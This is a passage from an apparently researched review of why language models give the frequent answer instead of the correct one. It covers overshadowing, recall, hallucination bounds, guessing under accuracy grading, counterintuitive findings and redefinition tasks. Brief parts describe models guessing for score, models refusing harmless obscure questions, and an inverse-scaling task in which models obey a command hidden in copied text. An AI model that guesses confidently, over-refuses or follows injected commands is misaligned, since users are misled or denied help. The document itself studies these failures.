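A model can also give the wrong answer because the question resembles a more common one. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this *knowledge overshadowing*, in which "North Korea" influences the answer so strongly that "singer" has little effect.

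To measure it, they built pairs of statements that share most of their tokens. Statement A consists of a shared part, a distinguishing part *a* and an answer Y_A. Statement B has the same shared part, a different distinguishing part *b* and the answer Y_B. A appears more often in training. Overshadowing occurs when the model reads the prompt for B and gives the answer to A. The *relative hallucination rate* compares how often this happens with how often the model answers A correctly:

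R = p(Y_A | shared part with *b*) / p(Y_A | shared part with *a*)

The model never confuses B with A at R = 0, while at R = 1 the distinguishing part makes no difference. In Bayesian terms, *b* then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the answer depends only on the prior. If A is 100 times as frequent as B, a model that ignored the distinguishing part and matched the training frequencies would give A's answer to both prompts about 99% of the time.

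Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, all true by definition. They set the ratio of A to B at 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1. R rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 added about as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. R also rose with the length of the whole prompt relative to *b*. In the North Korea example, "singer" is one word in a prompt of seven, so the relative length is 7.

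The third finding is that R also rose with the logarithm of model size, in models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which counts against the hope that scale will solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to compression, in which larger models generalise more efficiently from the dominant pattern and absorb the exception into it. The same lines predicted the results of fine-tuning ordinary models on invented facts in natural language, with an average relative error of 8%.

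Examples from larger models suggest that the effect is not confined to artificial text, although they are only anecdotes. Asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chat model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title to Kaplan, the author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. (The section on unlikely strings covers a decoding method that Zhang and colleagues designed against overshadowing.)

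### How scale can improve recall and increase overshadowing

Kandpal et al. and Smith et al. found that larger models recall more rare facts. This need not contradict Zhang et al., because R counts only one kind of mistake and divides it by success on the frequent statement, so it is not an error rate. In the invented example below, the larger model gives the correct rare answer four times as often as the smaller one, yet has a higher R.

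| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for A: answer to A | 50% | 90% |
| Prompt for B: answer to A | 20% | 45% |
| Prompt for B: answer to B (correct) | 10% | 40% |
| Prompt for B: anything else | 70% | 15% |
| R | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Where the smaller model gave nonsense, the larger model sometimes gives the correct answer and sometimes the frequent one. How much of the real result this explains depends on how often the trained models gave neither answer. They may not have done so often, because Zhang and colleagues trained them until they converged.

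The settings also differ. Every rare statement in the overshadowing experiments had a more frequent rival with nearly the same wording, and most trivia questions have no such rival. The request for references was even further from that setup, since any real and relevant paper counted as correct. Overshadowing also depends on relative frequency, so a model can still replace a fact that appears thousands of times with a similar one that appears a hundred times more often. The synthetic corpora had at most about 20 million tokens, which is tiny for models of this size.

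Most plausibly, a larger model recalls more obscure singers when the question clearly points to them, but may be more likely to name the famous neighbour instead when only one word in the question distinguishes the two. Testing this would require measuring both R and accuracy on the rarer statements in the same models.

### Stored but not recalled

Kandpal et al. and Smith et al. score only the answers, so their results don't show whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon et al. designed their test of 2,150 Wikipedia facts, introduced in the first section, to distinguish the two.

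A fact counted as encoded, or stored, if the model could continue the passage leading up to it, or answer a question placed at the end of that passage, in more than half of its gradable attempts. The model had to respond without thinking first, because it might otherwise work out the answer instead of remembering it.

A fact counted as known only if the model correctly answered all four questions about it without the passage. For the club where Oasis played its first gig, the answer to two of the questions was the club, and the answer to the other two was the band.

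As the first section reported, the strongest of the 13 models had stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking. Thinking reduced that share to 11 to 12%.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success and as not known after one failure. A model that passed each of the four questions 93% of the time, independently, would fail at least one of them on 25% of the facts. But the gap remains when the two directions are scored separately. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts on direct questions (which club?) and 74% on reverse ones (which band?). With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but had trouble producing it.

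Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. So in the strongest models, many failures on rare facts look like failures of recall.

Older and smaller models do lack many of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share encoded but not recalled grew with size and peaked at 40% when the models answered without thinking. Some of that growth was inevitable, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, and the smallest model had stored only 15%. Still, Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall.

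These figures may overstate how well the models recall rare facts. The text before each answer averages 116 words, and although the researchers removed guessable facts, some passages may have helped a model infer an answer it had not stored. Developers are also more likely to train models on Wikipedia than on other sources of rare facts. Rarer material remains difficult. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.43 on rural school dropout, though Smith and colleagues did not test whether the model had stored that material.

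### What thinking and retrieval can recover

When models thought first, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but got right only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular ones by 11.3. Models also answered more consistently across attempts when they thought first, which suggests that the gains did not come from more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that thinking helps a model find a stored fact, though they acknowledge that inference from other facts would produce some of the same pattern.

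A study of entity linking, the task of working out which Wikipedia article a name in a text refers to, found no such benefit from thinking. In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-VL, one trained to think and one not, on news-style passages with images in five languages. They formed 15 sets of rare entities, each containing the bottom 5% on one measure, such as page views or the number of Wikipedia languages with an article. Without retrieval, the 8-billion-parameter thinking model did no better than its counterpart on rare entities. The differences on three of these sets were −1.4, +0.9 and +0.3 points, none statistically significant.

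A likely reason is that an 8-billion-parameter model has stored little about these entities, so thinking has little to recover. However, Pengpun and colleagues did not measure whether the model had encoded the facts, and they compared two versions that were trained differently, whereas Calderon and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same model. Results on the reference test are also mixed. In Smith and colleagues' scores, Qwen3 8B rose from 0.05 to 0.11 with thinking, but the 14-billion-parameter version fell from 0.23 to 0.17 and the 32-billion-parameter version from 0.29 to 0.21. The decoding settings also differed, so thinking may not be the only cause. Even so, one should not expect every model that thinks to show the large recovery seen in frontier models.

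Retrieval raised the thinking model's accuracy by 18.8 points on the rarest entities, those with articles in the fewest Wikipedia languages, compared with 3.8 points on the whole test. The version without thinking repeated the PopQA pattern, with keyword search lowering its overall accuracy by 4.9 points but raising it by 12.6 points on the rarest entities. Pengpun and colleagues found that this version ran several searches without writing anything in between, which filled the prompt with irrelevant results. The thinking version searched less and refined its queries more often.

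In 72% of the best system's remaining errors, retrieval did not find the right article. In another 23.5%, the model considered the right entity but rejected it.

### Facts seen once

Some facts never appear in the training data, and a model cannot recover them by thinking longer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues develop the 2025 argument about birthdays and prove how often a base model must err on such facts.

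In their model of the problem, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all the others. Birthdays come close to this. The training data consist of N examples, each a question with either its correct answer or an "I don't know". The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

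error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures miscalibration by taking the answers to which the model assigns more than a set probability and comparing their share of the model's output with their share of the training text.

If sr is 20%, N is a billion and the model is perfectly calibrated, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each, so the model must get at least 18.9% of its answers wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate.

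An estimate due to Alan Turing explains why facts seen once predict errors about facts never seen. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often the next question will concern a birthday missing from the training data.

The errors that the theorem shows to be unavoidable are on facts missing from the training data. Facts seen once are only used to estimate how common the missing ones are. The proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a method that memorises everything after one reading, and its error rate comes close to the theorem's minimum. Real models do worse, as Kandpal and colleagues found, because they forget or never properly learn much of what they read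 only a few times.

The central step of the proof is that, because the answers are random, it makes no difference whether an unseen person's birthday is chosen before or after the model trains. No training method can anticipate a birthday chosen after training.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The answers are random and independent. A birthplace is easier to guess, because a name or nationality gives clues.
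- The training data contain no errors, and each answer has only one possible wording. The researchers expect more hallucinations when either condition fails.
- Users ask questions with the same frequencies as the training data.
- The model is calibrated, as base models tend to be. It therefore says "I don't know" about as often as the training text does, even when it has no information.

Post-training can break the last of these conditions. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not account for abstention or prompts.

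The bound also has no term for model size, and it does not explain fabricated references. Authors and publishers mention the same paper in many places, so the singleton rate for references should be low, but models often fabricate them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that recall of references depended heavily on network size.

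### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-trained models often guess when they could abstain, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. For a rare fact, the best guess is the most probable answer, which will often be the frequent one.

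If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% when L is 1 and 75% when L is 3.

The researchers tested this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had each model answer every question twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their reported accuracies and penalised scores.

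| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed about two thirds of the errors in three of these models. When the prompt stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the method improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

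The experiment shows what scoring by accuracy rewards, but it doesn't show that grading caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues support that claim indirectly, finding that only one of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also concede that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Some post-training has the opposite effect. Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which models learned to hedge on or refuse harmless questions because the subject was obscure.

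## Counterintuitive statistics and research findings

A language model can get a statistic or research finding wrong because it barely learned it, or because the truth isn't what people expect. Few writers mention the infant mortality rate in Chad and few readers have a firm belief about it, so a wrong answer is probably a guess. Other results are surprising, such as the increase in late pickups after daycare centres in Israel began to fine parents for them. A model that predicts fewer late pickups is giving the frequent answer, because most text about fines presents them as a deterrent.

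Popular myths usually have a settled correction, but researchers may still dispute a surprising research finding. A model's answer that is marked wrong may therefore be a defensible reading of the evidence.

### Figures that models barely absorb

In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) compiled about 120 English questions on each of the 54 African countries and tested Claude Opus 5 on them. The model answered 97.7% of the politics questions and 95.8% of the culture questions correctly, but only 26.0% of those on statistics such as fertility and mortality rates.

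The researchers suspect that the models do poorly because the figures, though public, are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. They didn't test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because British and American statistics also come from official tables. When they asked eight models the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, accuracy in English averaged 20% for Nigeria and about 50% for the other two. Journalists may repeat British and American figures in prose more often, which would fit the link between document counts and recall described in the previous section.

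Some of the gap between statistics and culture questions may come from the type of answer. A number can be close and still be marked wrong, because the grader allowed little more than rounding. Official sources also disagree on some figures, including fertility rates, but the researchers accepted only one source for each indicator.

The grader marked answers only as right or wrong, so it is unclear from the scores whether models substituted a more familiar number, such as a regional average. Without that evidence, the low scores seem to reflect missing knowledge rather than a conflict between the most frequent answer and the correct one. Afolabi and colleagues recommend retrieving answers from official tables.

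### Statistics the public gets wrong

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, looks for statistics that the public gets wrong. In its 2017 survey of 14 countries, people answered an average of 2.2 out of 12 questions correctly. Each question had three options, so random guessing would have averaged 4.

Questions about counterintuitive statistics would be a good test of whether models share the public's misconceptions, but there is little evidence. Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes a test that gave chatbots 365 questions, each in 108 wordings. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly chose 14% as North America's share of the world's waste when the prompt asked for an explanation in three steps, but chose 42% when it asked for museum poster text.

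The only sources for the scores are weak and secondary. A school library guide, WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, reports that chatbots far outperformed humans in early 2025 but still had some misconceptions. A student project, *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, found that every model beat chance and that newer models were not always better. Neither reports whether the models erred in the same direction as the public. The book *Factfulness* prints the 12 survey questions, so models may have learned those answers directly.

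### Forty policy results

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, by the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026), is the most direct test of language models on surprising research findings. It collects 40 policy evaluations from economics and social science, each based on at least one peer-reviewed study with a credible method for isolating cause and effect. It labels each case obvious, ambiguous or counterintuitive by comparing the result with what an informed layperson would expect.

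Three annotators with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine then predicted the results without seeing the answers, and were right 63 to 65% of the time. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so people seem to differ considerably in what they find intuitive.

Four models answered each of 40 cases ten times under each of five prompts, and 79.6% of the 8,000 answers were correct. Accuracy differed greatly between two question formats. On 14 yes-or-no cases the models scored 98.7%, but the answer to all 14 is "no", so a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%. On the other 26 cases, which the paper calls two-sided, the models had to choose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". They scored 69.3%, compared with 33% for guessing.

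On average, the models scored about the same on the eight two-sided counterintuitive cases (69.0%) as on the 13 obvious ones (68.2%). But the two hardest cases in the set, laws on carrying concealed handguns (38%) and daycare fines (39%), were both counterintuitive. The other six counterintuitive cases averaged about 79%. Scores on the eight cases also varied widely between models, with GPT-5.2 at 94.5% and GPT-4.1 at 43.2%.

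### The daycare fines

*A Fine Is a Price*, a 2000 paper by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reported that parents came late more often once they were fined for it, contrary to the intuitive prediction. On their account, parents had been punctual partly because they felt an obligation to the staff, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

A model can answer correctly by remembering the study. Working out the answer is harder, because guilt and the fine could each plausibly deter parents, and the model would have to judge that guilt had deterred them more. Nothing in the question indicates this.

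The two-sided prompts are about what would have happened if the policy had *not* been implemented, so the model also has to reverse the effect before it answers. The correct answer is that lateness would "decrease".

| What the model believes | Answer if it reverses the effect | Answer if it forgets to |
|---|---|---|
| Fines reduced lateness (intuitive) | Increase (wrong) | Decrease (correct) |
| Fines increased lateness (published) | Decrease (correct) | Increase (wrong) |

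A model can therefore fail even if it has learned the study's result, or score a point by accident if it has learned the intuitive story instead, so the 39% doesn't measure how many models had learned the result.

### Why thinking helped less on surprising results

Asking models to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious two-sided cases, but by only 13.8 points on counterintuitive ones, from 70.0% to 83.8%. In the paper's statistical model, this prompt multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on obvious cases and by about 4.8 on counterintuitive ones.

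According to He, the first step of the reasoning already contains the intuitive answer. A model that begins by listing how a fine affects parents will probably start with deterrence, and later steps only partly correct for this. The model generates its own arguments as evidence, and its prior influences which ones it generates. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts also helped little. It raised accuracy on these cases from 69.0% to 71.9%, so models mostly repeated the same mistakes.

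The reversed wording could also explain the result, and the experiment can't rule this out. With the plain prompt, models scored only about 70% even on results that people find obvious, perhaps because they often failed to reverse the effect. Thinking would fix that. Reversing the effect turns wrong answers into correct ones on obvious cases, but on counterintuitive cases it also removes the accidental successes in the top right of the table, so the net gain is smaller there even if thinking does nothing to strengthen the intuitive belief. Asking models directly what each policy did would separate the two explanations.

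Accuracy was not significantly related to a study's citation count. According to the paper, this suggests that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to reason with it. That inference is weak, because the benchmark includes only prominent studies, and citation counts don't show whether a particular model stored a given result. Testing whether models stored the results, as Calderon and colleagues did for Wikipedia facts, would be more informative.

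### When the answer key is disputed

The hardest case concerns "right-to-carry" laws, which make it easier to carry a concealed handgun in public. The benchmark follows a 2019 study by John Donohue and colleagues, which found that the laws increased violent crime. But John Lott argued the opposite in his book *More Guns, Less Crime*, and according to He, researchers still debate the question.

A model that answers "no significant change" here might be summarising a divided literature. That answer is marked wrong, just like a confident claim that the laws reduce crime, and the paper doesn't break down the errors for this case. The 38% is therefore poor evidence that intuition misled the models. The daycare case is a cleaner example, although it too concerns the result of a single experiment rather than the effect of fines in general.

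### Larger collections of findings

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun et al., 2025) tested 19 models on questions drawn from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals. The models were given a study's setting and had to predict whether the reported effect was positive, negative, mixed or not significant. The best model scored about 84% on economics papers.

Averaged across the benchmark's tasks, accuracy was 77.58% on positive effects but only 19.16% on findings of no significant effect. Such findings are also rare in the dataset, so "no effect" is an improbable answer in this literature. Accuracy had no significant link to citation counts in either this benchmark or the smaller one. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low helped when the model also saw a related study with a different result, but raising it further brought no consistent gain.

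Models' accuracy also seems to depend on whose expectations a result contradicts. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict different results. Seventeen were more accurate when the published result favoured the interventionist prediction. The average gap was 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones, and a gap remained after the researchers matched the questions for difficulty.

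In the questions used for the comparison, 57.7% of the published results favoured intervention, as did 59.5% of the models' predictions that matched either side. A model that had learned only this overall tendency would do better on the interventionist results, so the models' better performance on them need not reflect an ideological preference.

Results are similar for field experiments. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments. The models were 78% accurate but had trouble with topics such as ethnicity, ethical dilemmas and social norms. The daycare result falls under social norms, since it depends on how a payment changes one.

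Language models can also favor the expected answer over evidence in the prompt. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, wrote sets of logical constraints that could not all be true. One answer satisfied the most constraints, and another satisfied fewer but fitted expected biology better. When the prompt stated the constraints directly, Claude Opus 5 found the best-supported answer in 96% of cases. When the same constraints appeared as reports from different laboratories, it often chose the answer that fitted expected biology. The change affected GPT-5.6 Sol less. Part of the shift may be reasonable caution, because two laboratories that seem to disagree may have measured different things.

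### Forecasts of fast-growing series

Better models usually make better predictions, but Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an exception in series that grow ever faster and may then break off, such as epidemics and housing bubbles. They asked about 30 models for a range of possible values instead of a single number, and scored each forecast with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better:

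CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and y is the actual outcome. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise.

The score penalises extreme forecasts by their distance from the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 100 cases and a forecaster gave that number 90% probability. If the other 10% was on 10,000 cases, the score is 99. If it was on a million, the score is 9,999. The two forecasts would score the same on a yes-or-no question about whether cases will exceed 500.

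More capable models made worse forecasts of 50 simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention brought them down. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, compared with +0.61 on series with linear growth and a similar drop. More capable models detected the exponential trend and raised their 90th-percentile forecasts to follow it, while their 10th-percentile forecasts stayed about the same. Correlations were also negative on real data, at −0.54 for COVID-19, −0.67 for US house prices and −0.59 for hyperinflation.

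Selection may exaggerate these results. The growth trend broke in every simulated epidemic, and the researchers chose the three real datasets because their trends had also broken. A sensible forecaster who gave continued growth a 20% chance would have to put the 90th percentile on the growth path and would lose points on every such series. The measles data don't have this problem because they cover 1,339 state-level seasons from 1928 to 1962 without selection for severity. The correlation in those data was still −0.41 at 20 weeks, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.03.

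In a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no forecasting questions (+0.45) but worse on the matching numerical ones at the longest horizon (−0.42). Scoring only the yes-or-no forecasts would hide the worse numerical results. Among models with reasoning switched on, the numerical result was even worse (−0.56). In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, both larger size and post-training increased the error on simulated epidemics.

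A learned prior explains this only in part. The main tests used unlabelled numbers, so the models had no event to remember and followed the growth shown in the prompt. They seem to have given too much weight to recent growth and too little to the general knowledge that such growth ends. That would be the reverse of the daycare case, where the models relied too much on prior knowledge. But pretraining may also teach a general habit of continuing patterns, which would itself be a prior, and the experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

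Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. When they were given the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models did better. For hyperinflation, naming the series made no difference, although models correctly identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

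## Redefined words, constants and functions

The earlier conflicts were mostly about facts in the world, whereas a redefinition creates a conflict within the prompt. If a user writes that π is now 462, the prompt contains everything a model needs to answer that its first digit is 4. A model that answers 3 has used π's usual value.

The question about π comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger language models do worse.

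### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Contestants submitted at least 300 examples with correct answers, along with results from several sizes of GPT-3. The organisers then ran each task on other model families, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3.

An entrant could easily fake inverse scaling by labelling wrong answers as correct, because better models would then score lower. To prevent this, the organisers had crowd workers answer at least 50 examples from each task, and the workers agreed with the official answers 98 to 100% of the time. The organisers had a prize fund of $250,000 but awarded only third prizes of $5,000, because no entry met their criteria for the larger ones.

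McKenzie and colleagues sorted the 11 winning tasks by suspected cause. In the "strong prior" category, the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, and larger models seem to rely more on their training. The last column of the table shows how scores changed with size in Google's PaLM models, which Wei and colleagues tested later.

| Task | What the model has to do | Suspected cause | Trend on PaLM |
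|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Use a new meaning of a symbol or word | Strong prior | Falls |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quote a different ending | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore a command inside the text it is copying | Strong prior | Falls |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument that people often reject | Imitation of human errors | U-shaped |
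| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Easier distractor task | Falls |
| NeQA | Answer a negated question | Easier distractor task | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Easier distractor task | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose new information that would help answer a question | Easier distractor task | Falls |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its expected value, not its outcome | Misleading examples | U-shaped |
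| Repetitive Algebra | Do a sum after many examples that share one answer | Misleading examples | Rises |

On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model still scored lower than the smallest. It scored higher on the other two, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On Hindsight Neglect, scores fell from 47% to 20% and then rose to 88% as model size increased.

Performance can also improve with model size and then decline. This happened with several model families on Prompt Injection, probably because a model has to be fairly capable before it can follow the command hidden in the text.

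### The first digit of π

Redefine has 1,244 examples. In the best-known one, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must choose 4 or 3 as the first digit of π. In another kind, the model must treat an arithmetic expression as text, so the first digit of "998+109" is 9, although the sum, 1,107, begins with 1.

In every model family that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above 50%, the score expected from guessing, and in more than half of the families the largest model scored at or below it. PaLM's scores fell with each increase in model size, but adding one solved example to the prompt removed the decline.

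| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| One example, chosen at random for each question | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| One fixed example | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| The same fixed example with reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

The largest model gained 25 points from a random example, so much of its failure came from not treating the first line as a rule to apply, which is understandable in a base model. But 69% is still a poor score on questions that people find trivial. The steady rise in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes partly from small models doing worse when they had to write out their reasoning.

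The distractor explanation from the first section doesn't fit Redefine well, because the smallest PaLM model scored 71.5%, well above chance. A small model that only weakly associates π with 3 might repeat a digit it has just read, which would often be correct here. If so, the small models' high scores never showed an ability to reason with new definitions, and scores fell because larger models learned the usual meaning more strongly before they could set it aside.

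All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the decline is now mainly of historical interest.

### Swapped functions in Python

A programming language allows a stricter test because a redefinition in code has an exact effect. In Python, `len` returns an object's length and `print` displays the object. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names. After that, a programmer has to write `len(print(x))` to display the length of `x`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` and then crash.

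In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 Python functions from public code repositories. Each function had a description and called at least two of Python's built-in functions. Before each function, they added a line that swapped the names of two of these built-ins. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a version corrected for the swap.

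Every model tested this way preferred the wrong code every time. Accuracy was therefore zero at all sizes, so any effect of scale could appear only in the strength of that preference. In GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, two families trained mostly on ordinary text, the preference grew with size. The correlation between log model size and the log of the average penalty on the correct code was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for OPT, though each family had only a handful of sizes. In CodeGen, a family trained on code, the preference mostly stayed flat as size increased.

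Post-training did not help. The InstructGPT models did worse than the base GPT-3 models. Two later OpenAI models, made by further training a code model on English demonstrations, lost that model's advantage.

Probabilities were not available for the chat models, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two models chose correctly 10 to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. In a few longer conversations, the researchers hinted at the solution, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 still couldn't produce the right code.

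These models are also old by now. The design is still useful because the swap is neither false nor absurd. Python runs code that makes the swap, and some popular libraries redefine built-in names on purpose.

### Fifteen constants and sixteen units

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) conducted the most detailed study of redefinition, *Pitfalls of Scale*. They redefined 15 constants, including π, the speed of light, Avogadro's number, infinity and zero, and 16 units of measure, such as the minute and the byte. Both the new values and the questions had several levels of difficulty.

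| | π | The minute |
|---|---|---|
| Close value | 4.5 | 100 seconds |
| Distant value | 500 | 500 million seconds |
| Unrealistic value | −10 | −50 seconds |
| Another constant's value | the golden ratio, or Planck's constant | (not tested) |
| Easy question | What is its first digit? | How many seconds are in 2 minutes? |
| Medium question | What is π times 3? | How many seconds are in 3½ minutes? |
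| Hard question | What is the Earth's surface area? | How many seconds does a 42 km race take at 170 metres per minute? |

Stringli and colleagues tested 19 models from the Llama, Mistral, Claude, Cohere Command and Amazon Titan families. The models either answered freely or chose from a list. The researchers called an answer *anchored* if it was correct under the usual definition but wrong under the new one. In this report's terms, an anchored answer is the frequent answer.

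The next table gives the number of anchored answers, out of 15, for the two families with known sizes. The models answered freely, with no examples in the prompt. The "swapped" columns cover the harder substitutions, where the two constants differ by orders of magnitude. The last column shows how many of the hard questions each model could answer before any redefinition.

| Model | Unrealistic value, easy | Unrealistic value, hard | Swapped, easy | Swapped, hard | Hard questions correct without redefinition |
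|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 70B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 405B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 8 |

On hard questions with swapped constants, anchored answers, which use the constants' original values, became more common with model size in both families. Stringli and colleagues conclude that performance degrades with scale, but this is stronger than their results support, because they also report that larger models gave more correct answers after redefinition. Both kinds of answer could become more common because small models often gave answers that were wrong under either definition.

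A model can only anchor, meaning give the usual answer despite a redefinition, if it can work out that answer. Llama 8B could solve only 8 of the hard questions before redefinition, so it had fewer chances to anchor than Llama 70B, which could solve 12. Dividing each model's anchored answers by the number of questions it could originally solve gives about 38% for Llama 8B, 42% for 70B and 73% for 405B. This removes most of the gap between the two smaller models, but the largest still has a much higher rate. Mistral 7B, though smaller than all three, has a rate of 80%. These comparisons are rough because one answer moves a score based on 15 questions by almost 7 points, and because Mistral Large gave the usual answer more often after redefinition (11 times) than before it (8 times).

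On easier questions, more capable models often anchored less. Across all 19 models, those that did better on the medium questions without redefinition tended to anchor less when a constant took an unrealistic value (a correlation of −0.47). On the hard questions with swapped constants, the better models tended to anchor more (+0.67).

The unit results don't show a general decline in anchoring with model size either, although Stringli and colleagues describe one. On hard free-response questions about units with negative values, Mistral 7B anchored on 5 of 16 and Mistral Large on 2, while Llama 8B and 405B both anchored on 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most recent Claude model in the study, gave no anchored answers on units with distant or negative values, even when choosing from a list of options.

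Multiple choice made anchoring more common in many cases, probably because the list included the usual answer. On the hardest swapped questions, Llama 405B anchored on 8 of 15 when answering freely and on 14 of 15 when choosing from a list. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help with constants. Giving a few examples worked better, and half of the models anchored least on the hardest swapped questions when given examples.

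### When keeping the usual meaning is sensible

When π is redefined as −10, the expected answer in this experiment for the Earth's surface area is about −1.6 billion square kilometres. A reasonable person might still answer 510 million, because redefining π doesn't change the size of the Earth, and the formula 4πr² only works when π means 3.14159. Likewise, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 5 is about 7.07, whatever value someone assigns to the symbol √2.

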